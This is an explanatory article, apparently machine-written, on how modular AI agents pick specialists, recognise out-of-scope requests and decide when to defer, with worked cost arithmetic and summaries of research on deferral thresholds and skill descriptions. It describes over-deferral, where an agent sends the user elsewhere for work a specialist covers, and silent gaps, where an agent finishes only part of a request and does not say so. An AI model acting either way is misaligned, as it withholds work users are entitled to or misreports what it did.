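# When a modular AI agent should recognise that no loaded specialist covers a request

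## How a modular agent picks a specialist, and how the choice can fail

A modular AI agent is a language model that does part of its work through specialists, which are separate capabilities it can use when needed, each built for one kind of task. A company can give the agent a new ability by writing a file or connecting a program, without retraining the model. But before starting work, the agent has to decide whether any specialist suits the request and, if so, which one. It usually has only a few sentences about each specialist to go on.

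### Skills, tools and sub-agents

The simplest specialist is a tool, a function that the model can call, such as one that looks up the weather or refunds an order. Its developer supplies a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally lists the inputs the function accepts. The model usually doesn't run the function itself. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes an exchange in which the application sends the model the user's request and the list of tools. The model returns a structured call, for instance to the weather function with "Paris" as the location. The application runs the code and sends back the output, and the model then replies or makes another call.

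A skill is a set of written instructions, stored as a folder with a file named SKILL.md and sometimes scripts and reference documents. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new colleague. Anthropic released the format as an open standard in December 2025, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also reads it.

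In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each sub-agent is an agent with its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), standing instructions and tools, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. The main agent hands over a task, and the sub-agent works on it separately and returns only a summary.

### Descriptions first, contents later

An agent with fifty skills would waste most of its context window if it read every skill in full before each reply, so it starts with short descriptions. Anthropic calls this progressive disclosure, and Agent Skills' *Specification* divides it into stages. At startup, the agent loads only each skill's name and description, which take up about 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a request arrives, the model compares it with those descriptions. If one looks relevant, the agent opens the full SKILL.md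 file, for which the standard recommends fewer than 5,000 tokens, and follows it. The agent opens further files only when the work requires them. In Anthropic's PDF skill, for example, the main file points to separate instructions on filling in forms, which the model opens only if there is a form to fill in. Fifty skills therefore take up about 5,000 tokens at startup, while fifty full files at the recommended limit would take up 250,000.

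Sub-agents work in much the same way. The main agent sees a sub-agent's description, and the sub-agent's own instructions load only when it runs. With a tool, the model normally sees both the description and the schema from the start, but it never sees the code behind the function.

The agent therefore chooses a skill by its description, which carries "the entire burden of triggering", according to Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions*. *SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a hidden-body asymmetry, because the system that stores the skills can inspect their full contents, but the agent initially sees only a name and a sentence or two for each. If a skill mentions only in its fourth paragraph that it excludes contractors, the agent can't distinguish it from a skill that serves everybody before loading it. Writing and testing descriptions that show such limits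 is a separate subject.

Skill descriptions can also be missing from the list an agent chooses from. Codex caps its opening list of skills at roughly 2% of the model's context window, or 8,000 characters when the window's size is unknown. If a user has installed too many skills to fit, Codex first shortens the descriptions and then, for very large sets, may omit some skills and show a warning, according to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*. Because the agent can't see the omitted skills, it can correctly conclude that no loaded specialist covers a request even when a suitable one is installed.

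The router is whatever compares the request with the available specialists. Often the main model does this itself, without a separate routing step. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) calls this implicit routing, in which the model decides whether to open a skill while it is also planning, reading files and solving the task. Other designs make the choice in a separate step. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for workplace agents, has a planner that uses a language model to break the request into steps and match each step against the names and descriptions of the available tools, scripted conversations and other agents. AWS offers a router that sends simple requests straight to a sub-agent and falls back on a supervising agent when it detects no clear intention. The router can also be a plain search index that ranks descriptions by similarity to the request and returns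 the top one, without using a language model.

### An office assistant with four specialists

An imaginary assistant serves the staff of a mid-sized company. It can discuss anything a general language model can, and it has four specialists.

| Specialist | Form | Description that the assistant sees |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | Sub-agent | Books, changes and cancels trains, flights and hotels for business trips. |
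| Expense claims | Skill | Prepares claims for money that staff have spent on work, including travel and relocation costs. |
| IT access | Tool | Resets passwords and grants access to company systems. |
| Leave | Tool | Shows leave balances and files requests for time off. |

Five requests reach it in one morning:

- "Book me a train to Leeds on Tuesday." Travel booking covers this.
- "My trip to Oslo is off. Can you sort it out?" This is ambiguous. The employee may want the assistant to cancel the hotel, which is travel booking, or to recover money already spent, which is expense claims, or both.
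- "How much tax will I owe on my relocation payment?" No specialist deals with tax, although the words "relocation" and "payment" sit very close to the description of expense claims.
- "Write a short speech for Maria's retirement party." Nothing on the list comes near it.
- "Book my flight to São Paulo and get me the visa." Travel booking covers the flight, and nobody covers the visa.

The tax question and the speech are both out-of-scope requests, meaning that no loaded specialist covers them, even if the model's general ability or a person might. The tax question is also a near miss, which is an out-of-scope request that shares words, subject or form with a specialist. Zheng and colleagues give an example from audio software. A user who needs a recording transcribed could easily end up with a skill that synchronises subtitles to a video but doesn't produce a transcript, because both tasks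 involve speech, sound and timing.

### Selection and the scope check

Lee (2026), in *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not*, observes that every request raises two separate questions for an assistant. Selection is deciding which of its tools to use, and the scope check is deciding whether any of them covers the request.

The difference is easiest to see in a router that works by scores. Let $q$ be the request, $d_1, \dots, d_n$ the specialists' descriptions, and $f(q, d_i)$ a score for how well each description matches the request. The router picks the specialist with the highest score, so it always picks one unless the list is empty. Lee writes that a router of this kind has "no representation of absence". Suppose the tax question scores 0.6 against expense claims and less than 0.2 against the other three. The wide margin is evidence only that the other three are worse matches. If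 expense claims were removed from the list, the router would pick one of the others, although the question would be no more answerable than before.

The scope check is a separate test of whether any specialist $i$ can do what $q$ requires. That depends on the specialist's actual abilities, which the ranking does not measure and the description may not fully cover. Requiring a minimum score before any specialist runs is, on its own, least effective for near misses, where the assistant needs it most, because near misses score well by definition.

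A setting in the large providers' programming interfaces separates the decision whether to call a tool from the decision which tool to call. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes an "auto" mode, in which the model may call a tool or call nothing, and an "any" mode, in which it must call a tool but may choose which. OpenAI's equivalents are "auto" and "required". Under "any", the model cannot decline when no tool fits, so a tax question goes to one of the specialists even if none covers tax. Several of Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return an error if a developer tries to force a tool call, so developers who use them cannot remove the option of calling nothing.

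Having that option does not give the agent a reliable scope check. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a model set to "auto" calls a tool when the request maps to the tool's described capability and the answer is not already in the conversation. It replies directly for stable knowledge, creative work and small talk. Agent Skills notes that agents typically consult a skill only for tasks beyond what they can manage alone, so a request to read a PDF may not trigger a PDF skill even when its description matches perfectly. A log entry with no call is therefore hard to interpret, because there may have been no suitable specialist, or the model may have judged that it could do without one or overlooked it.

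### Four failures

Misrouting is sending a request to a specialist that does not cover it, as when the assistant opens the expense-claims skill for the tax question. Microsoft warns developers that an agent given a task outside its design "might return incomplete or irrelevant responses". An irrelevant response is in some ways the better outcome, because the employee can see that something went wrong.

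Misrouting can produce an overconfident specialist answer, a reply that carries a specialist's authority on a matter outside its competence. Suppose the expense-claims skill contains the company's relocation rules, including a ceiling on what staff may claim. The assistant replies that the payment falls under the ceiling, so the employee owes no tax. The ceiling exists but has no bearing on tax. Yet because the reply cites company policy and uses the right vocabulary, the employee has less reason to doubt it than a vague answer from a general chatbot. An assistant that opens the skill and finds nothing about tax can still back out. With a tool it may not get that chance, because by the time the result comes back, the function has run and a password reset or leave request has taken effect.

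The São Paulo request can lead to a silent gap, where part of a request is left undone, or done without the right specialist, and the user is not told. The assistant correctly picks travel booking and replies, "Your flight leaves at 10:40 on the 12th. The ticket is in your inbox." The reply is true, but the employee also asked for a visa and may not discover until the airport that nobody applied for it. Microsoft's planner attempts both halves of such a request, but Microsoft leaves it to the developer to make sure that some tool or topic covers each half. Selecting more carefully would not close this gap, because travel booking was the right specialist for the flight.

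A silent gap can also occur when a specialist exists but the agent doesn't use it. If an employee asks for help with a hotel bill and the assistant drafts the claim from general knowledge, without opening the expense-claims skill, the draft will look like a claim but may break three company rules. Liu and colleagues point out that strong agents can sometimes finish a task without the relevant skills, and that a high success rate can therefore hide a skill system that has stopped working.

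The opposite error is over-deferral, which means deferring when a loaded specialist covers the request. An agent defers when it runs no specialist and says so, whether by asking a question, answering from general ability, handing over to someone else or declining. For example, the employee asks for a train to Leeds, and the assistant over-defers by suggesting they contact the travel desk. This does less visible damage than a wrong tax answer, but employees who encounter it often enough will stop using the assistant, even for the things it does well.

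The Oslo request is a borderline case under this definition. When the agent asks "Shall I cancel the hotel, reclaim what you paid, or both?", it runs no specialist, although two specialists cover the likely meanings. The agent is right to defer because the employee has not yet said anything that settles the choice. Asking the same question about the train to Leeds would be over-deferral. Having too many candidates is different from having none, and Microsoft's Copilot Studio has long had a separate built-in topic for each case. The "Multiple Topics Matched" topic asks the user to choose, and the "Fallback" topic handles messages that match nothing. The newer mode with a planner does not use "Multiple Topics Matched", because the planner handles ambiguity itself.

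### When nobody fits and the agent can still help

The assistant may still be able to help when none of its four specialists fits a request. The retirement speech matches none of them, but a general language model will write a good one, so refusing it for lack of a speech-writing skill would be silly. Claude Code allows for this with a built-in catch-all sub-agent for tasks that do not suit a more specialised one.

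The assistant can explain what a visa application usually involves but cannot submit one, so an honest reply says that it booked the flight but did not get the visa. The tax question is harder because the general model can produce a complete, fluent answer that may even be correct. Whether it should answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how easily the employee could notice it, and whether anyone could undo it. A clumsy speech is easy to notice and takes a minute to fix, while a wrong tax figure may go unnoticed for a year and lead to a penalty.

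Microsoft's advice on control is similarly graded, but by the risk of an action rather than by fit. The planner may act freely on information lookups and simple requests, a human approves its work in medium-risk processes, and fixed rules govern payments and deletions. By the same reasoning, the right response to a request that no specialist covers depends on the risk, even when the wording is identical. Two employees might ask in the same words whether relocation money is taxable. If one is just curious, a general explanation and a word of caution will do, but if the other is filling in a tax return that evening, they need an accountant.

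## Deciding when deferring is better than using a specialist

The two employees who ask whether relocation money is taxable differ in how much a wrong answer would harm them. In 1970 C. K. Chow used harms of this kind to set a rule for whether a pattern-recognition system should classify an input or reject it and leave it to someone else. The rule also applies to an agent choosing between running a specialist and deferring.

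### The reject rule

Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs $w$ and a deferral costs $d$. Let $p$ be the probability that the best-matching specialist will deal with the request correctly. Using the specialist has an expected cost of $(1-p)w$, and deferring costs $d$ for certain, so the specialist is the cheaper choice when

$$(1-p)\,w < d, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{d}{w}.$$

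If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a deferral ($w = 10$, $d = 1$), the agent should use the specialist only when $p$ exceeds 0.9. If it is only twice as bad, the threshold is 0.5. Only the ratio matters, so a developer can estimate how many needless deferrals would be as bad as one wrong answer, without assigning a monetary value to either.

The probability $p$ reflects uncertainty about whether the specialist covers the request and, if so, whether it will do the job properly. A specialist that succeeds on 95% of the requests it covers clears a threshold of 0.9 only if the agent is about 95% sure that it covers this one. A specialist that succeeds on 90% never clears that threshold unless the agent can tell the easy requests from the hard ones. The agent only needs to know which side of the threshold $p$ lies on, not its exact value, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive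 Classification* (2020) points out.

### A thousand requests

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, of which its specialists cover 800, and its router always picks a specialist. The agent gets 10% of the covered requests wrong, which is 80 errors, and all 200 out-of-scope requests wrong, for a total of 280 errors.

Adding a scope check that catches 80% of the out-of-scope requests and wrongly rejects 10% of the covered ones stops 160 of the 200 out-of-scope requests and 80 covered ones. The other 40 out-of-scope requests become errors, as do 72 of the 720 covered requests that go ahead. The agent now makes 112 errors and 240 deferrals, and a third of the deferrals are over-deferrals.

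The check deferred 240 requests, of which a specialist would have answered 168 wrongly and 72 (30%) correctly. Deferring them is better when $168w > 240d$, which means when an error is more than about 1.43 times as bad as a deferral. Chow's rule gives the same threshold, because it says to defer when the probability of a correct answer is below $1 - d/w$, and 0.3 is below that value exactly when $168w > 240d$.

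There is also an upper limit on how bad an error can be, relative to a deferral, before this check alone no longer justifies running the agent's specialists. Here the limit is about 6.8 times as bad. Of the 760 requests that pass the check, the specialists get 648 (85.3%) right. With $w = 10$ and $d = 1$, that is below the threshold of 0.9, so the agent should defer on those requests too. The total loss is 2,800 for the router without the check, 1,360 with the check, and 1,000 for deferring on everything. Raising the specialists' success rate on covered requests to 95% would bring the success rate on requests that pass to exactly 0.9. A finer score that picked out the safest of the 760 would also help.

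The lower limit depends heavily on the share $s$ of requests that are out of scope. If the check performs as before, the break-even ratio is $(0.1 + 0.7s)/(0.01 + 0.79s)$.

| Out-of-scope share | Errors without the check | Errors with it | Deferrals | The check pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 90 | 100 | 10 deferrals |
| 1% | 109 | 91 | 107 | 6.0 deferrals |
| 5% | 145 | 96 | 135 | 2.7 deferrals |
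| 20% | 280 | 112 | 240 | 1.43 deferrals |
| 50% | 550 | 145 | 450 | 1.11 deferrals |

When the specialists cover nearly every request, checking for uncovered ones mostly interrupts work that would have gone well. A team that tunes its check on a test set in which half the requests are out of scope will find the check worthwhile even if it raises many false alarms. The team may then deploy it where only one request in a hundred is out of scope.

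Real cost ratios can be close to these limits. For a content-moderation system, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) calculates the cost of human review as the reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly rate, and the cost of a mistake as the business lost when customers leave because of undetected errors. A mistake cost only about 1.6 times as much as a review (a review-to-mistake ratio of about 0.64). At that ratio, the check in the example would barely save money if a fifth of requests were out of scope, and would lose money if only a twentieth were.

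### Error rate against answer rate

Many teams can't put values on $w$ and $d$ but do know what error rate they would tolerate, or how many deferrals their staff can handle. They can use what statisticians call selective prediction, in which the agent acts only on requests whose estimated $p$ is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both the error rate and the answer rate, which is the share of requests the agent handles without deferring. In the example, the check lowers the answer rate from 100% to 76% and the error rate among handled requests from 28% to 14.7%.

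If the agent defers on requests in order of increasing $p$, each deferral reduces expected errors by less than the one before. The reduction is $1-p$, which is almost one for the first request. Under Chow's rule, the agent stops deferring at the request for which $1-p$ equals $d/w$. The slope of the curve of errors against deferrals at that point is therefore $d/w$, a result of Chow's that *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates. A team that picks a point on the curve therefore also sets the value of an error relative to a deferral, whether or not it means to. If ten more deferrals would remove one more error and the team declines them, it is valuing an error at less than ten deferrals.

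Even a perfect check must defer on some minimum share of requests to reach a low error rate. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives this minimum as $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ for a base error rate $\mu$ and a target $\alpha$, when each answer is either right or wrong. Reducing errors from 28% to 5% therefore requires deferring on at least 24.2% of requests. The check in the example defers on 24% but still leaves 14.7% errors, because some of those deferrals are on requests that would have been answered correctly.

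Lee's router, which chooses among 70 actions on a device and can pass requests on, has one such operating point. It kept 376 of 600 requests on the device, an answer rate of 63%, and misrouted 9 of the 150 that needed delegation.

Some designs set the threshold for deferring to fit a budget. *ReDAct* (2026) describes an agent that runs on a small model and can call a larger, more expensive one. It uses 100 trial episodes to choose a threshold at which the agent should make five such calls per episode on average. This avoids having to estimate how much damage errors do, but the threshold then reflects what the team can afford, which may bear little relation to that damage.

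### When someone else takes over

Chow's reject rule assigns the same penalty $d$ to every deferral, however well the recipient handles the request. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped that assumption and called the resulting approach learning to defer. They proved that the reject rule is the special case in which the recipient's expected loss is the same on every request.

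Suppose the recipient is right with probability $q$, and its mistakes cost as much as the specialist's. Deferring now costs $d + (1-q)w$, and the agent should use the specialist when

$$p > q - \frac{d}{w}.$$

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives this threshold for a small language model that can pass its work to a larger one. With $w = 10$ and $d = 1$, the threshold is 0.9, as before, if the recipient is always right, 0.85 if it is right 95% of the time, and 0.6 if it is right 70% of the time. This changes the conclusion about the 760 requests that passed the scope check. Handing them all over is better only if the recipient gets more than 95.3% of them right, and a busy travel desk may well fall short of that.

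Whether to defer depends on how well the recipient would handle the particular request. Madras and colleagues imagine a melanoma-screening model that is bad at spotting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should decide those cases itself, despite its doubts. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when deferring carries no penalty, the best policy is to defer exactly when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about that case. They add that the model's training should take the expert's abilities into account. In their example, a simple classifier can fit only one of two groups of patients or customers, and the expert already handles the larger group perfectly, so the classifier is most useful if it learns the smaller one. By the same logic, a company gains little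 from a specialist for requests that its staff already answer quickly and well.

The formula is misleading when no competent recipient exists. As $q$ falls towards zero, so does the threshold, and the agent would run a specialist on almost anything. The formula counts a failed handover as a wrong answer, but an employee who is told that nobody can arrange the visa is better off than one who wrongly believes that somebody has. For a plain refusal, Chow's original rule is the better guide, with $d$ set to the penalty for leaving the task undone and saying so.

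When a task has several steps, the value of deferring also depends on when the agent does it. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that two half-finished tasks can be equally likely to fail even when a quick question would rescue one and nothing would rescue the other. Deferring whenever the risk passes a threshold is optimal only if the benefit of intervening rises with the risk. Deferring is usually most useful before the first irreversible action, so the agent should check whether a specialist covers the request before, for example, resetting a password.

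### Costs and probabilities in practice

How harmful a mistake is, compared with deferring, usually varies across an agent's actions. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen et al., 2026) compares two actions that each have a 20% chance of being wrong, a search that the agent can repeat and a transfer that nobody can reverse. A gate based only on uncertainty treats them alike. In a simulation, 14.75% of tasks had a harmful side effect under such a gate. This fell to 7.02% with the paper's system, which weighted the probability of failure by its consequences and also considered whether the action could be undone. A simpler gate that ranked actions by probability times consequence did slightly better, at 5.82%, but sent 45% more actions to a human for approval. The simulation used assumed values for how well each safeguard works, so these figures compare ways of allocating scrutiny and don't predict results in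 a live system.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) assigns separate costs to the mistakes of a robot that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. Carrying out an instruction that the robot lacks the means for costs 3, carrying out an unsafe one costs 20, and asking about a clear one costs 1. If the only doubt is whether the robot has the means, it should act when it is more than two-thirds sure that the instruction is clear. If the doubt is about safety, it needs to be about 95% sure. Derner describes these costs as the operator's preference, not an estimate, and the same applies to the costs an office assistant's developer would set. The developer could let the leave tool show a balance at low confidence but require high confidence before it files a request.

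The probabilities are harder to obtain, and the next sections discuss how an agent might estimate them. Errors in these estimates directly worsen the agent's decisions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that an agent which overestimates its chance of success by a fixed amount in effect lowers its threshold for acting by that amount. They tested eight language models on decisions such as loan approvals and hotel bookings, and found the models overconfident in 201 of 304 cases. Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its overall accuracy at 80% and achieved 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments. With a single threshold for every kind of request, such a model would defer too often on some kinds and too rarely on others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification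 Reliability* (2000) had already shown that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The equivalent for an agent would be a separate threshold for each specialist.

Coarse probability estimates can also stop an agent from acting on clear instructions. Derner asked a model the same question ten times and used the share of votes as a probability. The votes were often unanimous, and in two of six model set-ups, a gate that relied on them never carried out a clear instruction. Adding graded scores for ambiguity, feasibility and risk fixed this.

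There is only poor evidence that a model will defer at the right times just because the prompt states how much worse a wrong answer is than handing over. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the accuracy at which each model handed over half its decisions, which ranged from 53% to more than 100%. A figure above 100% means that the model would hand over most decisions even if it were always right. They then told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as handing over, so the models should hand over when their accuracy is below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice in 63.9% of cases with this instruction and 62.0% without it. It reached 78.8% only when it also reasoned at length first, and GPT-5-mini reached 87.1% with more reasoning.

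In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the penalty for consulting an expert was so large that even a correct answer from the expert scored less than a wrong answer given alone. Seven models still consulted the expert on between 20.8% and 94.1% of questions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found the opposite failure, in which models kept answering as the penalty for errors rose, even when abstaining would have scored higher. Stating the penalties therefore does not reliably stop models from deferring too much or too little.

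Calculating the expected score outside the model works better than letting the model decide when to defer. You et al. kept the answers of eight models and their expert fixed, and used a simple expected-score rule to choose between each model's answer and the expert's. The rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices, where a right answer earned one point. A rule that used only each model's average accuracy did just as well as one that used its confidence in each question. A developer without trustworthy probabilities for single requests could therefore start with a measured success rate for each specialist. That rate has to come from real traffic, including the out-of-scope requests that the router sends to the specialist, or it will overstate $p$.

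### What conformal guarantees cover

Conformal methods do not require calibrated probabilities. They use any score, along with a calibration set of past requests whose outcomes are known, to choose a threshold that keeps a specified type of error below a specified level. They assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration requests and future requests are equally likely to have come in any order. The guarantees differ in what they bound and are easy to overinterpret.

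The classical version produces a set of labels that contains the right one with, say, 90% probability. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (2024) uses such sets to decide when a dialogue system should ask a clarifying question. For the cancelled trip to Oslo, the set might contain both travel booking and expense claims, and the assistant would ask which the employee meant. An empty set suggests a request unlike anything in the calibration data, and the retirement speech might produce one. The tax question is less likely to, because it resembles expense claims, and its set may well contain only that specialist. The 90% figure doesn't apply to such a request, because none of the available labels is right.

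Other methods bound the harm done by the agent's actions. In Feng, Du and colleagues' *CORA* (2026), a separate model scores the risk of each step that a phone agent proposes, and the agent carries out only steps below a threshold. With $n$ calibration examples, the method picks the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{\text{harmful steps below the threshold} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With $\alpha$ set to 0.01, Feng and colleagues' formula guarantees that the harmful steps an agent carries out on its own make up at most 1% of all the steps it proposes. They describe the limit as 1% of the steps it carries out, which is a stronger claim. If the agent carries out only a tenth of its proposals, up to 10% of the steps it carries out could be harmful without breaking the guarantee.

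*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) bounds the error rate among the answers a model gives, which is closer to what a user experiences. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the errors among accepted answers and adds a margin for the limited sample. It then keeps the threshold with the highest answer rate whose upper limit on the error rate is below the target. If none qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable. The amount of data a team needs depends heavily on how the margin is calculated. To certify an error rate of 5% with 90% confidence while trying 20 thresholds, Hoeffding's simpler formula requires 1,060 accepted answers with no errors, while the exact Clopper–Pearson limit requires 104. The proof divides the permitted chance of failure among all the thresholds tried. The paper's pseudocode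 omits this step, but anyone implementing the method should include it.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that an overall guarantee can hide failures in one rare but critical field of a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment, among many harmless fields. They therefore calibrate each kind of field separately. Guarantees for single steps also weaken over a long task. Lin and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, the risks add up, so twenty steps with a 1% risk each allow a risk of up to 20% for the whole task.

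Exchangeability is the assumption that a working agent is most likely to break. Each new specialist changes which requests are out of scope, and employees change what they ask as they learn what the assistant can do. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, and the error rate exceeded its target in 14 of 16 cases. When several agents confer, the assumption can fail even if the requests stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), sets built to contain the right answer 90% of the time did so only 74% of the time once an agent saw its peers agree on a wrong answer.

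A developer may be able to notice a large shift without knowing any of the right answers. For example, *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) reports that 96% to 100% of the prediction sets were empty after a change of dataset. A slow rise in near misses would be harder to notice, because near misses score well and their prediction sets may not be empty. To catch it, somebody has to check a sample of the requests that the agent accepted and recalibrate the threshold when the errors among them exceed the target.

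## Describing specialists so that the agent finds them and sees their limits

How well a threshold for deferring works depends on how accurately the agent estimates whether a skill covers the request, and the agent starts that estimate from the skills' descriptions. A vague or overly narrow description leads the agent to overlook a skill that would have helped, while an overly broad one leads it to open the skill for requests that the skill doesn't cover. Most published advice focuses on keeping agents from overlooking skills, and some of its remedies make misrouting more likely.

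### What the guidance recommends

Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skills for Claude* says a description should state both what the skill does and when to use it. The guide rejects "Helps with projects" as too vague, and "Creates sophisticated multi-page documentation systems" because it omits when to use the skill. Its good example of a description for a project-planning skill includes words users are likely to type, such as "sprint" and "create tickets". Agent Skills recommends phrasing the description as an instruction ("Use this skill when...") and describing what the user wants to achieve, not how the skill works internally.

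Agent Skills also advises authors to "err on the side of being pushy" by listing situations where the skill applies even if the user never names its subject. Someone who writes "my boss wants a chart from this data file" should get the data-analysis skill without mentioning CSV files. *skill-creator.md*, Anthropic's instructions to Claude for drafting new skills, explains that this is because Claude tends to "undertrigger" skills, leaving them closed when they would be useful. *Skilldex* (2026), which describes a package manager for skills, attributes this mainly to descriptions that are too short, too generic or badly worded. Poor descriptions can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overlook skills whose descriptions they can match correctly when matching is their only task.

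There is less guidance on describing limits. Anthropic's guide suggests adding "negative triggers" when a skill loads for irrelevant requests. Anthropic's own skill for Word documents has one, which mcp-methods' *Writing Effective Skills* quotes: "Do NOT use for PDFs, spreadsheets, Google Docs." In *Shell + Skills + Compaction*, OpenAI's advice to developers, Guo (2026) goes further and treats the description as a decision boundary, which should tell the model when to use the skill, when not to, and what to do instead.

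Guo's evidence comes from Glean, a company that sells a workplace assistant. When Glean introduced skills, correct triggering fell by about 20% in targeted tests, then recovered after the company added negative examples and edge cases to the descriptions. The description of Glean's account-research skill now excludes updating the stage of a sale in Salesforce and handling support requests. Guo explains that such exclusions help most when several skills look alike at a glance. Neither company reports how many requests it tested or how often skills ran when they should not have.

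Exclusions can also do harm. In *SkillSeam*, Kang (2026) added "not-for" labels to a loosely organised collection of 16 skills, and accuracy fell from 91.0% to 85.7%. With about 100 tasks in each condition, the drop is about five tasks and could be chance. Kang's explanation, which is still useful to anyone writing an exclusion, is that the labels described a boundary without making the condition for using the skill easier to observe. "Not for working out tax" names something the model can look for in a request, unlike "not for complex cases".

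Some designs rely less on the wording of descriptions. The standing prompt in OpenAI's Codex (reproduced in Willison, 2025) instructs the model to ask a brief clarifying question if it is unsure whether a skill applies. Claude Code has a setting that lets only the user start a skill, which Anthropic recommends for work with side effects, such as deploying software. The setting also hides the skill's description from the model, so the agent may conclude that nothing covers a request when the user could have started the right skill by typing its name.

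### A description for the expense specialist

The office assistant's expense skill began with this description:

> Prepares claims for money that staff have spent on work, including travel and relocation costs.

A version that follows the guidance might read:

> This skill prepares claims for money staff have already spent on work, including travel and relocation costs. Use it when an employee wants to be paid back or asks what the company will reimburse, even if they don't say "expenses" or "claim". Do not use it to work out or explain tax, including tax on relocation payments, or to book or cancel travel.

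This description is about 350 characters long, well under the standard's limit of 1,024. Unlike the old description, it rules out the question about tax on a relocation payment. It leaves out Guo's third element, what to do instead, because a line such as "no specialist covers tax" would become false once the company installed a tax skill, and nobody would think to look for the outdated line in the expense skill.

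The exclusion helps only if the router reads it. A search index that ranks descriptions by similarity may now score the expense skill higher for the tax question, because the new description contains the word "tax" twice. *Signals and Queries* (2026) argues more generally that similarity to a description cannot represent a near miss. It proposes storing sample messages with each skill, including both messages that should trigger it and near misses that belong to neighbouring skills.

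*SkillAxe* (2026) offers a way to find weak boundaries before testing. It extracts the phrases that should activate a skill and the phrases that should not, turns each into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context), and takes the smallest distance between the two groups:

$$\min_{e^-,\,e^+} \bigl(1 - \cos(e^-, e^+)\bigr).$$

The closest pair in the new expense description is probably "relocation costs" and "tax on relocation payments", so a developer should expect mistakes there and write most of the test requests about those two topics.

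### Testing when the skill opens

Agent Skills sets out a test for descriptions. The skill's author writes about 20 realistic requests, labels 8 to 10 that should open the skill and 8 to 10 that should not, and runs each three times with the skill installed. A request passes if the agent opens the skill in more than half of the runs when it should, or in fewer than half when it should not.

The requests that should not open the skill ought to be near misses, because a request for a Fibonacci function tests nothing about a skill for spreadsheets. For the expense skill, the set might include these:

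| Request | Should the skill open? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| "I paid for the client dinner myself, what now?" | Yes | Whether the agent recognises the need without the word "expenses" |
| "My hotel bill lists the tax separately. Do I get all of it back?" | Yes | Whether the exclusion is too wide |
| "How much tax will I owe on my relocation payment?" | No | The near miss that prompted the exclusion |
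| "Does my moving allowance count as income?" | No | The same near miss without "tax" or "relocation" |
| "Cancel my hotel in Oslo." | No | The border with travel booking |

The author uses about 60% of the requests to find failures and revise the description, and keeps the other 40% to check whether each revision also works on requests that did not guide it. Agent Skills warns against copying words from failed requests into the description, because that fits the description too closely to those requests. The author should instead find the general category behind the failure. For example, "work out or explain tax" is a better exclusion than "tax on relocation payments", and the question about the moving allowance would test whether the general wording works. Five revisions are usually enough. The author keeps whichever version scores best on the held-out requests, even if it is not the last,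 and then tries it on 5 to 10 new ones.

The test takes only 60 runs a round, but its default settings are lenient towards misrouting. With three runs and a threshold of 0.5, a near miss fails only if the skill opens at least twice. If the skill opens with probability $r$ on each run, the test catches the near miss with probability $3r^2 - 2r^3$, so a near miss that opens the skill 30% of the time passes in 78% of tests. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense if overlooking the skill and opening it wrongly are about equally harmful, but it is far too permissive for a specialist whose mistakes do ten times as much harm as a deferral. Allowing no openings in ten runs would let the same near miss through only 3% of the time.

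The held-out set is also small. It contains 40% of the 20 requests, or eight, of which perhaps four are near misses. A skill that wrongly loads on a third of all near misses has a 20% chance of getting all four right. Anthropic aims for a skill to load on 90% of relevant requests and calls its targets aspirational. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* reports that automatic tuning of descriptions improved triggering on five of the company's six public document skills, but does not give the size of the improvement.

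The agent passes on the tax question by leaving the expense skill closed, even if it then makes up a tax figure, so tests of the whole agent also have to check what it does next. The score also depends on which other skills were in the library when the author tested it, so it may no longer hold after a colleague installs one with a similar description.

### A library in which every skill pushes

Pushy wording is a sensible way to get an overlooked skill used, but every author can do the same. *Claude Code's 17 Official Skills*, a developer's review of Anthropic's own skills, quotes a spreadsheet skill that applies "any time a spreadsheet file is the primary input or output" and a presentation skill that applies "any time a .pptx is involved in any way". If an employee wants a sales spreadsheet turned into slides, both descriptions match, and opening both skills may be right. But the presentation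 skill's description also matches when an employee asks whether a .pptx attachment is safe to open, even though the skill can't help with that.

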